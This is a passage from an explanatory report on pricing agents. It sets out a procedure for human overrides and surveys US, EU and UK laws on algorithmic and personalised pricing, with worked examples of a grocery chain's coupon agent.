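| Evidence | Two randomised experiments | Past records and a model | One randomised experiment and simulations |

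None of the three cases shows how overrides affect a reinforcement-learning agent that learns from the prices people set, or how rivals respond to overrides. However, Normann and colleagues found in the laboratory that human control of an algorithm may increase competition.

### A procedure for overrides

In an emergency, or when a price is plainly wrong, a person should override the agent at once and write the explanation later. Most overrides are less urgent and can go through four steps.

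1. **Record the reason.** The manager notes what she knows that the agent doesn't, such as a rival's closure or a faulty delivery of stock, and sets a date on which the override ends. "The price looks too high" doesn't count as a reason, because it adds no information. None of the studies tested whether writing down reasons improves overrides. The step costs little, though, and the later steps depend on it.

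2. **Predict the effect.** The software estimates profit and sales at both prices, and the manager writes down her own estimate. Zalando's experiments support this step best, because its forecasts did pick out the overrides worth keeping. They are weaker support for blocking the rest automatically. A forecast also can't judge an override based on a fact it doesn't have, so a poor score should lead to a question before it leads to a refusal.

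3. **Test a sample.** The company applies most approved overrides and randomly leaves some products at the agent's price. Zalando has shown that this is practical, but also that it takes a lot of data. Even with about 100,000 affected articles, the estimated effect on profit was uncertain by 17 percentage points either way. A smaller company can't judge one override like this. It would have to combine months of overrides with the same kind of reason, and follow sales until the stock is gone.

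4. **Feed the result back.** The agent should learn which prices came from people and why. Suppose rain is coming, and the example shop's demand will fall from 100 − 2p to 80 − 2p units a day. The manager cuts the price from $30 to $25, sells 30 units and makes $450. At $30 she would have sold 20 and made $400, so she was right. But an agent that doesn't know about the rain sees sales drop from 40 to 30 after a price cut, and may conclude that lower prices reduce sales. If the records include the rain, and the shop kept a few similar products at the agent's price, the agent can learn the correct lesson.

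CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research by Maxime Cohen and others, also warns that overrides change the demand signals an algorithm learns from. No live test here compares agents trained with and without labels giving the reasons for overrides, so feeding results back has the least direct evidence of the four steps. A company can use old records to check whether the labels help, by training one version of the demand model with them and one without, then comparing how well each predicts the results of past price experiments.

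## Meeting the law on algorithmic prices

The records that help a company improve its agent also help it answer regulators. No single law covers pricing agents. American states have passed most of the new rules since 2025, which vary with the product, the seller and the data used to set the price. A pricing team can sort the rules by asking whether the agent uses rivals' data, whether it uses personal data, what the company must tell customers, and what records it must keep.

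### Does the agent use rivals' data?

The Sherman Act, the main federal competition law, bans agreements that restrain trade, but two sellers don't necessarily make such an agreement by buying the same pricing software. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on this in August 2025 in *Gibson v. Cendyn*, the case about Las Vegas hotels. It held that competitors may independently choose the same supplier, as long as they haven't agreed among themselves to use the software or follow its advice. The licences also left each hotel free to price its own rooms. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, this was the first federal appeals ruling on pricing algorithms.

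The ruling left open what happens when competitors agree to use the software and follow its prices, or when the software pools and shares their confidential information. Lower courts have disagreed on this. In 2024 a Washington state court let a claim against the software company Yardi proceed under the strictest standard, which treats price-fixing as illegal whatever its effects. A Tennessee court had applied a milder test to RealPage in 2023, partly because the landlords had not left all their pricing decisions to its software. In 2026 an Illinois court dismissed a claim about hotel software because the plaintiff had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. A seller that can reject its software's advice is therefore in a stronger position, but pooling confidential data remains risky. A Justice Department official has warned that competitors who knowingly agree to set prices using each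 other's confidential data could face criminal charges.

California's AB 325 has applied to every industry since 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review, it covers any pricing method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. Using or distributing such a method is illegal if it is part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or if the user or supplier coerces somebody into adopting the recommended price. The law doesn't define coercion and the courts haven't yet settled what it covers, so a supplier that makes its recommendations hard to refuse risks breaking the law.

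The definition appears to include software that reads rivals' published prices, though using it is illegal only with a conspiracy or coercion.

New York and Connecticut have stricter rules for rented homes. New York bans landlords from setting rents or occupancy levels on the advice of software that performs a "coordinating function". Morgan (2026), in *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing*, describes it as the first such law in the country. Since 1 January 2026, Connecticut has banned software that processes competitors' unpublished rents or occupancy figures to advise a landlord on what to charge or whether to leave a home empty. Reports that only give existing rents in aggregate remain legal if they make no recommendation.

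New Jersey's law on rent-pricing software takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* notes that the law treats a mixture of public and confidential data as confidential, so mixing them doesn't avoid the rules. The law also covers software that uses much the same algorithm to advise several owners in a way that helps them coordinate prices.

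None of these laws clearly covers two agents that learn separately from their own sales and published prices, as the agents in the collusion simulations did. A company could find that its agent punishes rivals' price cuts and still be within the law.

### Does the agent use personal data?

Almost none of the new rules on personal data apply to an agent that sets a product's price from its stock, costs and total sales. Alibaba's AIGP, for example, does not use individual profiles. Once data about a shopper affects the price she sees, which rules apply depends on where she is.

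| Place | Sellers covered | Main rule | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York State | Most businesses | Notice next to the price | 10 November 2025 |
| Maryland | Large food shops and grocery-delivery services | No higher food price for one shopper because of her data | 1 October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retail sellers and delivery services | Ban, with exemptions | 1 July 2027 |
| Connecticut | Other businesses selling online | Notice, with exemptions | 1 July 2027 |
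| New Jersey | Sellers of groceries and other covered goods | Ban, with exemptions | 1 August 2027 |

The New York statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 349-A*, defines personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. Removing names from the data therefore isn't enough, because an account number or a phone's identifier would still count. The law exempts insurers and many financial companies, and lets ride-hailing companies use location data to calculate a fare from the trip's distance and duration.

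State laws also differ on prices set for groups of shoppers. The Connecticut and New Jersey definitions include prices set for a group of consumers. Maryland's legislature removed the words "group of consumers" from its ban before passing it. A seller whose agent charges 500 similar shoppers a higher price would therefore clearly need an exemption in New Jersey, but in Maryland it could argue that it hadn't set the price for a specific consumer.

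In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the One Fair Price Act, which would replace the notice requirement with a ban. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), dated 24 November, describes the bill as still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. She has until the end of the year to act, according to PYMNTS's *New York Governor Weighs Signing Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The ban would start 180 days after the bill became law, so if she signed on 31 December, it would take effect at the end of June 2027. The duty to display a notice remains until the ban takes effect.

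New York City's council separately approved a similar ban on 12 November 2026, by 44 votes to 5, according to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, supports the ban and has 30 days to sign it. If he does nothing, it becomes law anyway. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects the ban to take effect a year after he signs, so companies should plan to comply by late 2027 even if the governor vetoes the state bill.

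### Which discounts are exempt?

A coupon agent gives different customers different final prices, which these laws are meant to restrict. But each ban has exemptions for discounts, and most coupon programmes will depend on those exemptions.

Maryland's exemptions are the broadest. Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) lists promotional offers, temporary discounts meant to retain customers, prices in loyalty schemes that any consumer may join, and prices for shoppers who consent to provide their data. Connecticut exempts specified discounts, loyalty schemes, and offers meant to win or keep customers. Supermarkets should therefore see little immediate change, according to Food Trade News' *Connecticut Becomes Second State to Restrict Dynamic Pricing* (2026), because most rely on ordinary promotions and digital coupons.

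New Jersey requires more openness. A discount qualifies for an exemption if the seller publishes who is eligible, and a loyalty scheme must be voluntary and have uniform terms. The seller generally can't use the data used to set an exempt price for another purpose without the customer's consent. A company that uses its loyalty records in several models would have to separate those records.

The New York State Senate's pending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), has the most detailed exemptions. It would allow discounts based only on what a customer has bought from the seller, when she bought it, and what she returned or cancelled. The seller would have to disclose that it uses these records, and could combine them only with data on membership of its loyalty scheme. The seller would also have to offer the discount to everyone who meets the published conditions.

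These conditions would rule out several of the coupon systems described earlier. Alibaba's shopping-cart discounts were based on products that customers had not bought, which do not count as purchase history. The home-decor retailer's daily coupons depended partly on who opened emails and visited carts. The Taobao Live agent used roughly 300 facts about each situation, and nobody could turn its policy into conditions that a shopper could check. In addition, an online marketplace could generally base a discount only on the customer's history with the outside seller offering the product.

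Publishing a discount's conditions also has a commercial cost. If the seller announces a 20 per cent coupon for anyone who hasn't bought cheese in 60 days, regular buyers can wait for it. After Alibaba's cart experiment, the researchers advised retailers to make discounts surprising, which is hard to do when the law requires the seller to publish the rule.

### What must the company tell customers?

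New York already requires this notice beside a personalised price:

"THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA"

The seller must show the disclosure in the same medium as the price and at the same time, so a line in the privacy policy is not enough. The statute exempts discounts that bring an existing subscriber's price below the one in their contract, but it has no general exemption for coupons or loyalty schemes.

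*Your Data, Your Price*, by the law firm Proskauer, counts individual discounts as personalised pricing. The attorney general's consumer alert, summarised in Mondaq's *New York Enacts Legislation Requiring the Disclosure of Algorithmic Pricing*, lists companies' own apps and loyalty programmes as common places for it. A company should therefore assume that a coupon needs the notice when an agent uses the customer's data to choose the coupon's value.

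Connecticut's notice, for online sellers outside the retail ban, is blunter:

"THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA"

The notice isn't required for a discounted price or a genuine market price, so a seller must know what it would have charged without the customer's data. For the example shop, that could be the price the agent picks for an average customer. If that price is $28 and the agent uses a customer's data to charge her $30, the shop must show the notice. A team that lets its agent choose every price separately, with no common starting price, would struggle to know when to show it.

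New York City's ban will also give customers the right to ask which personal data a business considered in setting a price, and how. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that this right covers lawful personalised discounts too. Simple coupon rules are easier to explain than a neural network's prices, because the network doesn't produce a simple reason and a list of 300 inputs would probably not satisfy the customer.

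### What records must the company keep?

The clearest duty is in New York City's ban, which requires a business to maintain procedures for answering customers' questions. The city can demand the procedures and the data behind them. Fines can reach $1,000 per violation, and each affected customer or transaction counts separately, so 5,000 unlawful coupons could cost a business up to $5 million.

Most of the other laws don't prescribe a log, but a seller will need one to prove that it qualifies for an exemption. For each personalised offer, the log should contain:

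- the normal price, the discount and the final price;
- the version of the policy that chose the offer;
- every personal fact the policy used, and where the company got it;
- the published condition the customer met, or the cost difference that justified the price;
- the notice the customer saw.

A company that buys pricing software should also record which competitors' data the software uses and whether that data is public. It should keep evidence that staff can reject the software's recommendations, such as the share they have rejected.

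Much of this overlaps with the records that off-policy evaluation needs. But the company should delete inputs that it can no longer use, because New York's bill would ban companies from retaining personal data to facilitate unlawful personalised pricing.

Good records also let a seller fix a violation quickly. Maryland gives a seller 45 days after a notice to correct the problem, and the state may not take action if the seller does so. Otherwise, fines can reach $10,000 for each violation and $25,000 for a repeat. Under New York's current law, the attorney general must send a warning letter with a deadline before seeking penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. The pending bill would raise the penalties to $5,000 for the first violation and $20,000 for each later one.

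### A grocery chain's coupon agent in two states

Suppose a grocery chain has large stores in Maryland and New York and a free loyalty scheme. Cheese costs $10 on the shelf. Each week an agent uses a member's purchases at the chain to choose a coupon for 0, 10 or 20 per cent off. A regular buyer gets no discount and pays $10. Someone who has stopped buying gets the largest coupon and pays $8.

The coupons are probably lawful in Maryland. The regular buyer pays more than the lapsed one because of her data, but the law exempts loyalty schemes that anyone can join and offers meant to keep customers. If the chain instead used her data to charge her $11 at the till, it isn't clear that any loyalty exemption would apply.

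The discount exemptions in the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) apply only to its section on food prices. The Act separately bans covered sellers from using protected-class data in a way that denies a customer an advantage others get. This data includes information that identifies a trait such as religion "by implication". Suppose the agent learns that people who buy kosher food will buy cheese without a coupon, and stops sending them any. Their purchases may reveal their religion, and the agent has used those purchases to withhold a discount. The chain should remove such purchases from the agent's inputs and then compare the coupons each group receives, since other purchases could reveal the same trait.

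In New York the chain may run the same agent today, but it should show the state's notice with each coupon price. Loyalty-scheme offers aren't exempt. It is less clear whether the regular buyer's $10 price needs the notice, because it is the ordinary shelf price but the agent used her data when it decided not to lower it. The cautious choice is to show the notice to every member whose data the agent used.

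If the governor signs the bill, the notice will no longer be enough. The table compares the rules for several versions of the agent. It is based on an interpretation of the legal texts, and courts have not yet ruled on most of these points.

| What the chain does | Maryland | New York now | New York under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its own purchase records to choose coupons | Probably lawful | Lawful with a notice | Lawful with published, uniform conditions |
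| Adds browsing or abandoned carts | Probably lawful for a loyalty or retention offer | Lawful with a notice | Unlawful |
| Raises one shopper's food price above the shelf price | Unlawful unless an exemption such as cost applies | Lawful with a notice | Unlawful |
| Withholds coupons from a random tenth of eligible members | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Conflicts with uniform treatment |

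The last row is a problem for measurement, because holdout groups and agents that explore both work by treating similar customers differently. Under the bill, every member who met the published condition would have to get the coupon.

The chain could keep learning by letting the agent choose the published conditions instead of each person's coupon. For example, everyone who hasn't bought cheese for 60 days might get 20 per cent off in one region and 10 per cent off in another. The bill requires a loyalty discount to reach all members in a local market or in a commonly used distribution channel, so it makes sense to test whole markets. But comparing ten regions is much less precise than comparing thousands of customers. The chain should also have a lawyer check the design before the test starts.

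### Federal action in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on personalised pricing. By March 2026 members of Congress had introduced several bills against it, including one covering grocery stores, but none had passed, according to another briefing on Mondaq. James Comer, who chairs the House oversight committee, opened an investigation that month and wrote to ride-hailing companies and booking websites.

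Complying with a state's notice rule doesn't protect a company that misleads customers in some other way, because the FTC can still act under its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. A seller that advertises the same price for everyone and then charges some people more is an obvious target. The FTC's inquiry into Instacart, its orders to nine sellers and its draft policy of August 2026 all point towards more scrutiny.

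### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU required a notice before New York did. Since May 2022, its Consumer Rights Directive has obliged online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if automated decision-making personalised the price. The directive doesn't prescribe the wording or require sellers to explain how they worked out the price. The duty doesn't apply to prices that merely follow demand. The EU's data protection law applies separately to the customer data used to set the price.

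The EU's Price Indication Directive also restricts agents that change prices often. A shop that announces a price reduction must generally show the lowest price it charged in the previous 30 days. If the example shop charged $25 for a single day last week and $30 since, it can't advertise $27 as a reduction. An agent that explores low prices therefore limits the price reductions its company can announce for the next 30 days. The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, scheduled for proposal in late 2026, which could tighten the rules on personalisation.

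The UK did not adopt the EU's duty to disclose personalised prices, which took effect after Brexit. UK sellers may use dynamic pricing but must not mislead customers about it. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without going to court first.

### Disclosure, bans or audits?

Disclosure is the mildest remedy because it leaves the seller free to set prices and lets customers decide whether they mind. The National Retail Federation, a trade group, challenged the notice New York requires as compelled speech and lost. The court called the notice "plainly factual", according to The Fashion Law's *Algorithmic Pricing on Notice*. But a shopper can't tell from the notice whether her data raised or lowered the price, so a coupon carries the same warning as a surcharge. A shopper who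 sees the notice on every offer may also stop reading it.

There is little direct evidence on how shoppers respond to these notices. Polls show that people dislike personalised prices, but not whether they leave when a notice appears. A seller could find out by showing the notice to a random half of its customers in a state that doesn't require one.

Supporters of a ban argue that a notice leaves the shopper to protect herself from a company that knows far more than she does. The sponsors of New York's bill write in Bronx Times' *Governor Hochul* that companies use personal data to find the most each customer will pay. An agent rewarded only for profit would use such data in this way. Some customers might not pay more, however, because the most profitable price for them is lower.

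Opponents focus on those customers. Drew Ambrogi of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called New York's bill "a ban on savings" in a press release quoted by PYMNTS. That is an overstatement, because the final text allows discounts based on purchase history. The Business Council of New York State (2026) made a narrower and stronger objection to an earlier version, arguing that shops could no longer offer a customer an extra 10 per cent off a coat left in her cart. The final version lets a shop advertise a generally available discount to win her back, but a special price triggered by her cart still appears unlawful.

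Consumer groups worry about the opposite, that sellers will raise their shelf prices and then present personalised prices as discounts. Consumer Reports wants Connecticut to make sellers publish the terms of exempt discounts, and to let customers sue. New York's bill partly addresses the worry by requiring discounts to be measured from a price that the shop has openly offered for a substantial recent period. A shop could probably still meet that requirement by keeping the higher shelf price long enough.

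Bans on using personal data to set prices may also miss the Instacart case, which did most to promote them. The audit found no sign that Instacart's software raised bills based on shopping patterns or browsing history, although Morgan writes that it did. Most of these bans would not cover a random price test that ignores personal data.

Audits can test such claims, but they take skill and money. Investigators must identify which companies personalise prices, trace the data those companies use, and separate the effect of that data from ordinary price changes. Maryland's attorney general asked for one lawyer and one technologist to enforce the new law, at about $325,000 a year. The state's legislative analysts weren't convinced that there would be enough complaints to justify extra staff.

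Regular audits don't guarantee compliance either. Morgan notes that the FTC restricted Meta's use of data in 2019, and that independent assessors still found substantial problems in 2021. A pricing auditor could at least go beyond reading policies and repeat the company's own check, by feeding the agent different customers' data and comparing the prices.
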